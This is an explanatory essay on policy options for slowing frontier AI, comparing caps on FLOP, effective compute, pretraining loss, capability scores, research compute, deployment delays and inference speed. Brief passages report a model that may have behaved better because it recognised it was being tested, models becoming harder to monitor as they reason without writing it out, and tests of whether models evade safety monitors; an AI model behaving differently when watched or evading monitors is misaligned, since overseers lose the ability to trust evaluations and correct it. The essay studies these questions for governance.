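Critics of slowing AI worry most that the slowdown would end suddenly. According to AI Impacts, the law behind it could expire without being extended, a court could strike it down, or a rival's breakthrough could frighten the government into repealing it. International agreements can also collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites the nuclear treaty New START, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which by its account lasted barely two years.

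felipecalerof argues that a short slowdown can be worse than none. Preparation is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. If the cap ends before then, the overhang makes progress faster in exactly that period. A large overhang also gives companies and governments more to gain from breaking the rules. In year 5 of the running example, a developer that ignored the cap could get two and a half years ahead of those that obeyed it.

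Enforcement also gets harder, because more people can afford large runs as hardware improves. If chips improve 30 percent a year in cost-effectiveness, a run of a given size costs about a quarter as much after five years. Even at the start, hiding a small share of chips could be enough to break an agreement. AI 2040, a scenario of a negotiated slowdown, assumes that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000. In 100 days, those chips could complete a run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which the cap in the running example wouldn't allow until year 3.

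A cap in one country also gives others a chance to catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Suppose its largest training runs were also nine times as large. If American runs then doubled each year while Chinese runs quadrupled, China would overtake in a little over three years. But the overhang of unused American chips would serve partly as a reserve, because the government could lift the cap if China got too close.

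### How quickly developers could use the chips

The 32-fold figure describes what the chips could do, and developers might take a while to reach it. AI Impacts compares two simple models. In one, a developer that resumes larger runs catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes its old rate of growth from where it stopped and never makes up the lost time. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between, and doubts that history offers a good enough parallel to settle the question.

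A developer may not catch up fully, partly because it would lack experience with runs of intermediate size. A run of 10^28 FLOP should go better if the developer completed one of 10^27 the year before, because larger runs bring new hardware failures and unstable training, and settings that worked at a smaller scale may stop working. Catching up would also take time, because the developer has to connect the chips, move customers elsewhere and prepare several times as much data before starting a run that takes months.

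If a developer quadruples the size of its training runs at each step and each step takes four months, it would need three steps, or about a year, to close a 32-fold gap. That is much slower than an instant jump but more than twice as fast as uncapped growth. AI systems that do much of the engineering could shorten the time further.

### Lifting the cap gradually

Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time was worth. They add that the overhang may never cause a jump, because governments could keep the limits or lift them gradually.

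For the running example, the table gives the first year developers could start a run of each size under each choice, ignoring the engineering delays. In the fourth column, the limit grows eightfold a year from year 5 instead of disappearing.

| Size of run (FLOP) | No cap | Cap ends in year 5 | Limit grows eightfold a year from year 5 | Cap stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^27 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
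| 6.4 × 10^27 | 3 | 5 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 2.6 × 10^28 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1.0 × 10^29 | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |

If AI becomes dangerous at 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, a cap that ends suddenly in year 5 still delays that point by two years. If it becomes dangerous at 1.0 × 10^29 FLOP, the same cap delays it only by the time the engineering takes, and training runs grow from the smallest in the table to the largest in one year, instead of three without a cap. With the gradual increase, this growth takes 2.7 years, and the largest run still happens 1.7 years later than it would have without a cap.

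So when the cap ends matters as much as the size of the overhang. felipecalerof recommends keeping a slowdown in force through the dangerous period and adjusting the rate as evidence comes in. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume in a worse position, but sees more promise in choosing how fast progress proceeds. Ending the cap gradually, though, requires a government that can keep to a schedule while companies with large stocks of chips press for a faster one.

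### A cap that keeps pace with hardware

A government could also set the cap so that the overhang doesn't keep growing. The stock of AI computing power has grown much faster than chips have improved, because the world spends more on AI chips every year. Spending can't keep rising forever, and once it levels off, the stock's growth will fall toward the rate at which hardware improves. A cap that rises more slowly than that rate would let the overhang grow indefinitely, while one that rises slightly faster would eventually use it up.

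If cost-effectiveness keeps improving by 30 percent a year, both the 2023 proposal for growth of 58 percent a year and the yearly doubling in the running example would pass this test. But if chip spending leveled off in year 5, with a 32-fold overhang, using up the overhang under the yearly doubling would take a little over ten more years.

Until spending levels off, a cap would have to let training runs grow 2.5- or 3.3-fold a year to avoid creating new overhang. Such a cap would hardly slow training, since Epoch AI expects growth to fall to about 3.6-fold a year without one. A cap that slows AI much in the next few years will therefore create some overhang unless chip purchases slow too.

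### Chips that a rival can destroy

AI 2040 proposes allowing the overhang to grow and destroying it if the agreement fails. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a deal between the United States and China broke down, they could resume their race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, compute would take about two to four years to increase that much. AI research would then go faster than if the two countries had never made the deal.

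Under the scenario's solution, each country could disable or destroy chips the other builds after the deal. Each could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers. Alternatively, the countries could build those data centers within easy reach of their rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's chips without killing anyone or attacking its homeland. If the deal failed, both would return to roughly the compute they started with. The threat would also discourage cheating, because a country that left the agreement would lose its new chips.

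The threat to destroy a rival's data centers may become less credible as the chips in them become more valuable. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, AI does most paid work and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. A government that carried out the threat would expect to lose its own data centers and much of its economy. Destroying chips also wouldn't undo algorithmic progress. The plan slows that progress but requires developers to publish their training methods, so both countries would resume the race with better algorithms than they had before the deal.

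On the forum where the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms keep improving. The commenter guessed that this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. It would prevent most of the hardware overhang but also leave fewer chips for other uses of AI.

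## Capping effective compute or pretraining loss instead of FLOP

A cap on FLOP restricts developers less as algorithms improve. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even with no limits on its internal research. If he is right, even a limit frozen at the running example's year-0 level might not slow such a developer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for safety duties to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California's and New York's laws. Lawmakers would have to lower it again as methods improved.

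A law could instead limit a measure that reflects algorithms as well as compute. The main candidates are effective compute, pretraining loss and scores on a capability index.

### A shrinking FLOP allowance

Effective compute is

E = C × A

where C is the training compute in FLOP and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If E may only double each year, C may change by a factor of 2 divided by the growth in A. When efficiency triples, raw compute has to fall by a third. When efficiency rises sixfold, raw compute has to fall by two thirds. Published estimates for the frontier include both rates.

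| Year | Effective compute allowed | FLOP allowed if efficiency triples each year | FLOP allowed if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

The year-0 run takes about 39,000 H100s and 100 days. By year 5, about 5,000 H100s could complete the largest legal run in the same time if efficiency had tripled every year, and about 160 could if it had risen sixfold every year. Because the run would need fewer chips, the regulator would have to watch far more companies.

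An annual doubling limit is also much stricter for effective compute than for FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year without a cap and sixfold under the FLOP cap. A sixfold cap on annual effective compute growth would therefore be as strict as the FLOP cap until the pace of algorithmic progress changed. If AI researchers raised the efficiency gain to 64-fold a year, the six doublings in the earlier research example, effective compute would grow 128-fold a year under the FLOP cap. Under the sixfold cap, developers would have to cut raw compute by 91 percent a year.

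A developer at the limit couldn't use a better algorithm to train a more capable model, but it could use one to train an equally capable model with less compute. It would therefore still have a reason to look for better algorithms, and the unused gains would build up. If algorithmic efficiency tripled and chips quadrupled each year, ending the cap after five years of the doubling limit would allow a 7,776-fold jump in effective compute, compared with 32-fold under the FLOP cap.

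### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The most direct way to measure A is with reference training runs. The developer trains several small models with an old recipe and several with the new one, then compares the compute each recipe needs to reach the same loss. If the old recipe needs 3 × 10^21 FLOP and the new one needs 10^21 FLOP, A is 3. Before long, nobody could check the result at full size, because once A reached 100, matching a run of 10^26 FLOP with the old recipe would take 10^28 FLOP.

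The developer can avoid the full-size comparison by fitting a scaling law, a curve of loss against compute, for the old recipe and reading off how much compute that recipe would need to reach the new model's loss. But loss changes slowly with compute, so a small error in the loss causes a large error in the estimate. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, tripling effective compute from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss only from 1.880 to 1.869. An error of 0.01 in the loss would therefore change the estimate of effective compute more than twofold, which is over a year of growth under the doubling limit.

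Estimates of effective compute based on benchmarks can differ greatly from those based on pretraining loss. Ho and colleagues score Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 on their capability scale and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, at 2.22. By their formula, that difference corresponds to about 11 times the training compute. The two models have nearly the same pretraining loss, so a loss-based measure would show almost no gain. Part of the benchmark gain comes from longer reasoning, so the regulator would also have to decide how many tokens a model may use during the test.

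A also varies with scale, as it did for the Transformer, and with the task. For example, better data can help much more on exams than in predicting ordinary text.

Overtraining makes the definition of effective compute ambiguous in another way. The 228-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 10^26 FLOP but reached a loss that a compute-optimal model could reach with 4.7 × 10^25. If the regulator multiplies FLOP by the quality of the recipe, overtraining counts toward the limit like any other training. If it defines effective compute by the loss the model reaches, a limit of 10^26 would let the developer use 7 × 10^26 FLOP to train the small model to the same loss as the 913-billion-parameter one. The small model would then take a quarter as much compute per token to run.

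Developers would have a strong incentive to report a low A. They could lower it by tuning the old recipe carefully and the new one carelessly, or by comparing the two at a scale where the new methods help little. An auditor would need the details of both recipes to catch this, but companies guard those details closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

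Anthropic has used effective compute to decide when to test its models rather than to limit them. The first version (2023) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary commitment that ties safety measures to capabilities, defined "scaling" as making AI systems more capable through more training compute or better algorithms.

The policy called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In June 2024, Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached the fourfold threshold, although it solved 64 percent of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Ho and colleagues' scores support Anthropic's statement, since the difference between the two models corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase in compute. A model can evidently improve a lot on an important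 task before its effective compute has increased fourfold.

The October 2024 version extended the three-month interval to six months. According to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic would do a comprehensive assessment if six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since the last one. At 12-fold growth a year, effective compute grows fourfold in just under seven months, so the two triggers would come at about the same time. Anthropic also used the idea of effective compute in its threshold for automated research, which covered AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling."

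The third version, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, relies more on judgment. According to the summary page *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic must discuss how the risks have changed if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in its previous risk report. The research threshold, whose wording Anthropic clarified in April 2026, is now AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

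Anthropic knows its own algorithms better than any regulator could, and it still moved away from using a numerical threshold of effective compute to trigger testing. It may have had other reasons, but the change gives some reason to doubt the measure. An error in a cap would also do much more harm than an error in a testing trigger. It could decide whether a training run was legal, whereas the same error in Anthropic's trigger might delay a model's tests by a few months.

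### Pachocki's proposal

A limit on pretraining loss would remove the need to calculate A, because loss reflects compute, data and algorithms together. Letting effective compute double each year from 10^26 FLOP is equivalent, under the refitted Chinchilla formula, to a loss limit of 1.880 in year 0, 1.873 in year 1 and 1.851 in year 5. A developer with better algorithms would reach the limit with fewer FLOP.

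Pachocki argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to compress or predict a very large body of data. On this view, pretraining loss summarizes progress across many skills. It also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before RL begins.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model had already reached 0.732. At the pace METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would enter that range in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier pace.

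Pachocki proposes that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements." They wouldn't cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. His proposal would be a fixed limit that developers raise in steps, rather than a growth cap, but a regulator could also put loss limits on a schedule.

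### Four problems that Pachocki names

Larsen and colleagues list four problems, which Pachocki acknowledges. One is that different companies' losses are hard to compare. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, but the companies test on different data and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60.

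This problem looks solvable. The regulator can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead, and test every model on the same new text. Ivanov made a similar correction for 19 open-weight reasoning models. The models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and using one type of text rather than another hardly changed the main result. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

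Loss also doesn't correspond to evaluations that developers can act on. No one can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can help build a weapon or evade a monitor. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Another problem is that nobody knows the floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Suppose a developer lowers its model's loss from 0.73 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.40, the developer has eliminated 9 percent of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.67, it has eliminated half. The same reduction in loss could therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

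The floor and the lack of actionable evaluations both make it harder to decide when to slow down. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about either, because they think developers should slow down now.

The remaining problem, progress outside pretraining, is the most serious for a cap. In Ivanov's data, open-weight models' ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed pretraining loss, about half the pace at the open-weight frontier. If that ratio holds for the leading companies, freezing pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

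OpenAI gained 18 points on the public ECI in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss. The frontier as a whole usually gains 16.6 points a year. RL was new then, so developers probably couldn't keep up that pace for long, but a loss limit starting in mid-2024 would hardly have slowed OpenAI during those months.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees that companies should share loss data but objects to basing a limit on loss alone, partly because loss doesn't reflect gains from RL. A limit between GPT-4.5's loss and o3's would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similar reversals are possible among Anthropic's recent models, though the difference is smaller. A limit of 0.240 would have allowed Claude Opus 5.5 and blocked an internal model from August that scored 1.6 points lower on Anthropic's capability index.

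Kaplan also argues that developers could make the loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, train partly on a different objective, or let the format of the training data differ from that of the test data. According to 机器之心's account, none of this has to weaken the model after RL. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer gives up nothing by having a high one.

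Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, because it assigns zero probability to something that occurs, but could still be extremely capable. A developer could also raise the loss by a smaller amount by reserving 5 percent of the probability for a meaningless token. Every real token's probability would fall by 5 percent, but the model would still rank the real tokens in the same order. The loss would rise by 0.05, about as much as it falls in four months at OpenAI's recent pace.

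An auditor could easily catch either trick, but other cases are harder to judge. If a developer switches to predicting several tokens at once, its loss on the usual test may rise even though it had good technical reasons to switch. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities the developer may have hidden. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage on a known dataset.

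Kaplan's last objection is that a loss limit would push developers toward smaller pretrained models and more intensive RL. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. A FLOP cap that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive.

Kaplan considers this shift dangerous because RL can magnify mistakes in how developers reward a model. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports its statement that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through post-training at the same time. Lower scores are better, and the models with stronger pretraining did better:

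| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better because of it. Results from four models from one company can't establish whether stronger pretraining makes alignment easier.

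Letting pretraining loss keep falling also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well, and concludes that capping pretraining while leaving RL uncapped is the greater risk. That conclusion depends mostly on whether monitors keep up, and the evidence so far doesn't show that they will.

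### Support with conditions

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of the proposal, in which developers agree not to train models with lower loss for at least a few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and think developers could amend the standard as problems appeared. They consider a loss limit incomplete because it misses RL, but they think it would be harmful only if it crowded out better rules.

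They would want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki doesn't name one. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted algorithmic progress in pretraining, to prevent a large overhang.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more critical. He argues that any limit on the models a developer trains would let research continue, and that if China stole the accumulated discoveries, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that crossing a limit is safe. If he is right, Pachocki's milestones could make a temporary limit last a very long time, or developers could accept weak evidence.

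Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls pretraining loss a natural basis for limits under many possible rules. That seems right if the loss limit is one of several. Loss reflects the improvements in pretraining algorithms and data that a FLOP cap misses, and outsiders can measure it much more easily than effective compute.

### Limiting a capability score

The most direct alternative is to limit what the finished model can do. Kaplan suggests tracking a general capability score such as the ECI alongside loss. According to Faisal, Kaplan's proposal also includes tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica likewise argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

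The method behind the ECI assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark has one level of difficulty. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If α is 2 and the model is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 88 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can therefore get comparable ratings even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

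An index of this kind reflects RL, distillation, better data and better algorithms, as long as they improve benchmark scores. It also reflects inference compute, up to the amount the test allows, so the results depend on the test settings. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude models ran in their best internal configuration, while OpenAI's models ran in their public one.

A single score can also hide large differences between skills. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model could be very good at AI research, mediocre at everything else, and still fall under a general limit. Very hard benchmarks are also difficult to place on the scale, because few models do well enough on them to show how hard they are. The regulator would need to keep adding new tests without changing what the limit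 meant.

Kaplan argues that developers have less incentive to game such an index, because they would have to make their product worse or lie about it. This argument is persuasive for models they sell, but less so for internal models, which can be useful for research without impressing any customer. Kaplan therefore wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to unreleased models.

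Developers can't know a model's exact score before they train it. Suppose a law let the limit on Anthropic's index rise by 8 points a year, starting from Fable 5.2's score of 179.4. Anthropic's internal model from November scored 186.3, so the company would have to keep it out of use for about ten months. The company couldn't have been sure of this delay when it began training.

### The four limits compared

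| Limit on | What it catches | Who can measure it | Known before training? | How easily developers can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | Larger training runs, and RL if the definition includes it | The developer; auditors can check against chip records | Yes, closely | False totals are fairly hard to hide, but better algorithms are a legal way around it |
| Effective compute | Larger runs and better algorithms; data and RL only if A includes them | Mostly the developer, since A depends on secret methods | Roughly, from small runs | Fairly easily, by understating A |
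| Pretraining loss | Compute, data and algorithms in pretraining, but not RL or inference | Anyone with access to the pretrained model and an agreed test set | Approximately, from small runs | Easily and at little cost, unless auditors inspect the training |
| Capability index | Any improvement that raises benchmark scores, including RL and inference up to the test's budget | Anyone with access to the finished model | Only as a rough forecast | At a high cost for models on sale, more easily for internal ones |

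Effective compute describes the problem well, but it is the hardest of the four to verify. A limit on pretraining loss serves much of the same purpose and relies less on the developer's own calculations.

A regulator could combine limits that apply at different times. It could approve a training run based on its FLOP total and require the developer to stop if the loss reached a set level. The loss limit would help if a new algorithm worked much better than expected. Loss measured before the end of a run needs careful interpretation, though, because it often drops further when the developer lowers the learning rate. After RL, the regulator could use a capability index to decide whether the developer may use the model. This check would cover the gains from RL, but by then the model would exist and someone could steal it.

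## Additional limits on inference, research compute and internal use

A limit on FLOP, pretraining loss or capability scores applies to a training run or the model it produces. The developer still decides how much compute goes into research, which models help with research and how fast those models run. Researchers and AI executives have proposed rules for each of these choices, and some of these proposals would restrict algorithmic research directly.

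### A ceiling on research compute

Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. They count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes the models safer. This includes training runs, experiments, generating and filtering data, and the internal inference that supports all of these. The limit would cover RL, distillation, synthetic data and AI researchers, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide which FLOP belong to which model. The limit would do little about longer answers for customers, purchased examples or ideas that take almost no compute to develop.

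Their hypothetical company moves most of the compute it takes from research to its customers:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, when the output also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

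Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent ceiling starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. The company in the table uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities, counting the customer output it trains on. A 15 percent ceiling would cut its research compute to 23 percent of the previous amount. If its stock of chips quadrupled each year, research compute would return to its old level in about 13 months. A fixed ceiling lowers research compute once but doesn't slow its growth. To limit research compute to doubling each year while chips quadruple, a regulator would have to halve the ceiling annually, from 15 percent to about 0.5 percent by year 5.

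How much a ceiling slows research depends on how much compute matters compared with labor. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for that brings AI's share below 50 percent and strengthens the case for limiting research compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

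software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, cutting research compute to 23 percent would roughly halve the speed of software progress if labor stayed the same. The real slowdown would be larger, because AI systems supply much of the labor and the ceiling also covers the compute they run on.

A regulator could instead set minimum shares of compute for particular uses. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities. felipecalerof would combine a hard cap on total research compute with a progressive tax below it, and keep a cap on individual training runs as a backstop.

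The AI Futures Project also points out that a constant share provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. That time would be more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

### Verified disclosure

To enforce a ceiling on research compute, a regulator needs to know how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean propose a system with four steps:

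1. The company logs every job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and with what model or data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and classifies each job as capabilities work or something else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities work.
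4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Auditors would also need a complete inventory of the company's chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, including rules that don't mention compute, depends on such a system. For example, an auditor would have to know what all of a company's chips are doing to confirm that the company has kept a new model out of its research.

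Larsen and Dean say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is still large compared with a 15 percent ceiling. If the error is 6 percent of the company's total compute, the true research share could be as high as 21 percent.

Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures it publishes on how it allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research compute between July 13 and 20, and AI-driven research took about 12 percent. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the safety figure relies on best-effort labels for that one week.

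Gan reports that, according to Anthropic's registration statement for its stock offering, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more in the first half of 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research alone took about 70 percent, safety work would be about 4 percent of all compute, the same as in Larsen and Dean's example. Meeting the AI Futures Project's 25 percent minimum would then take about six times as much compute for safety work.

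These figures fall well short of what an auditor would need. They measure spending rather than chip-hours, and Anthropic says it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload." In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed in a White House accord to have independent auditors assess their safety controls, but Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

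### Why the categories overlap

Suppose a team finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. The model becomes less likely to do something its users didn't want, but it also becomes a better programmer and research assistant. Larsen and Dean would classify this as capabilities work. That is the cautious choice for a ceiling, but it could discourage some of the most useful safety research.

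The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most research will probably mix the two and companies know far more about it than regulators do. It would therefore require companies to publish the research they do with the minimum share of compute set aside for safety. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies may keep their best production code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

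In Gan's simulations, a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is loses little by committing to a fixed rule. The regulator loses much more by not knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities, because the answer affects how much delay and lost service each rule causes. In the worst case at Gan's main budget, the probability of a catastrophe is 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed regulator could have achieved.

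Customer service overlaps with research too. When a customer asks a model to fix a program, the company earns revenue and also gets a record of the model's attempt, perhaps with evidence of whether it worked. If the company later trains on that record, a job it correctly logged as customer service could become capabilities work.

Larsen and Dean handle this by recording whether customer output feeds into training and, if it does, counting the compute that produced it toward capabilities. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to train on customer data, and not to buy data that other companies generated with AI. This rule is simpler, but companies would lose a useful way to find and correct their models' mistakes.

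### Waiting before a new model helps with research

Another kind of rule lets a developer train a new model but delays its use in AI research. This slows the loop in which each model helps build a better one, but has less effect on gains from older models, human researchers or additional chips.

The proposed delays vary widely. The AI Futures Project suggests using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants a speed limit to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests that models with significantly greater capabilities face an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

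METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months indicates how much these delays would matter. At that pace, the newest model can complete tasks 5.7 times as long as a nine-month-old model can, 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as a model 60 to 90 days old, and only about 1.1 times as long as one 14 days old.

In modeling that Lifland reports, the 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in models. It would postpone automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout this period would postpone the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The second milestone probably moves more because the delays accumulate over several generations of models.

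annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes one way to enforce a wait. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, with an auditor. For the next 10 to 90 days, it could use that version only for safety testing. It could keep training the model during the wait, because stopping would build up an algorithmic overhang and encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency.

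The fingerprint shows when the wait began, but auditors would still have to check which models the company's internal jobs use and decide which of those jobs count as AI research. If the rule covered safety work, safety researchers would also have to use older models. Exempting them would avoid that but would again require separating safety research from capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project expects its nine-month rule to allow faster progress at first, and slower progress once models are more capable, than minimums for customer service and safety research would. The rule would also give the public access to new models before those models could speed up research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider research-compute ceilings about as good as delays or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a ceiling slows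 research immediately and a delay has more effect in the long run.

### A ceiling on inference speed

Aguirre (2025) pairs a training limit of 10^27 FLOP with an inference limit of 10^20 FLOP per second in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. The inference limit applies to the compute an AI system uses to produce its next output, divided by the time since its previous output. For a single model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the chips that run it.

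A speed limit is the only one of these rules that directly restricts how much inference a finished model can use at once. It would affect parallel attempts, search and large teams of agents, but a system could still do the same work more slowly.

Aguirre's limit is very high compared with current uses. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. Running the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model, they could generate 100 million tokens per second, enough for 2 million copies at 50 tokens per second each. A team of 1,000 copies, the number in Anthropic's second Fermat run, would use only 1/2,000 of the limit. To restrict AI research teams of that size, a regulator would need a ceiling of around 5 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

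The effect on customers depends on what counts as one system. Suppose a chatbot built on the same model serves a billion people a day and generates 10,000 tokens for each. It would use about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second in total, slightly more than the limit. Each conversation counted separately would be far below the limit. A regulator could exempt independent conversations, but would then have to distinguish a million unrelated users from a million agents working on one project.

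Aguirre proposes verifying the limits partly through hardware. Connected clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would send usage data to a remote "governor" and regularly need its permission to keep running. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

### Limits on algorithmic research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would go further and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Banning research is the most direct way to restrict algorithmic improvements, which a ceiling on research compute affects only indirectly.

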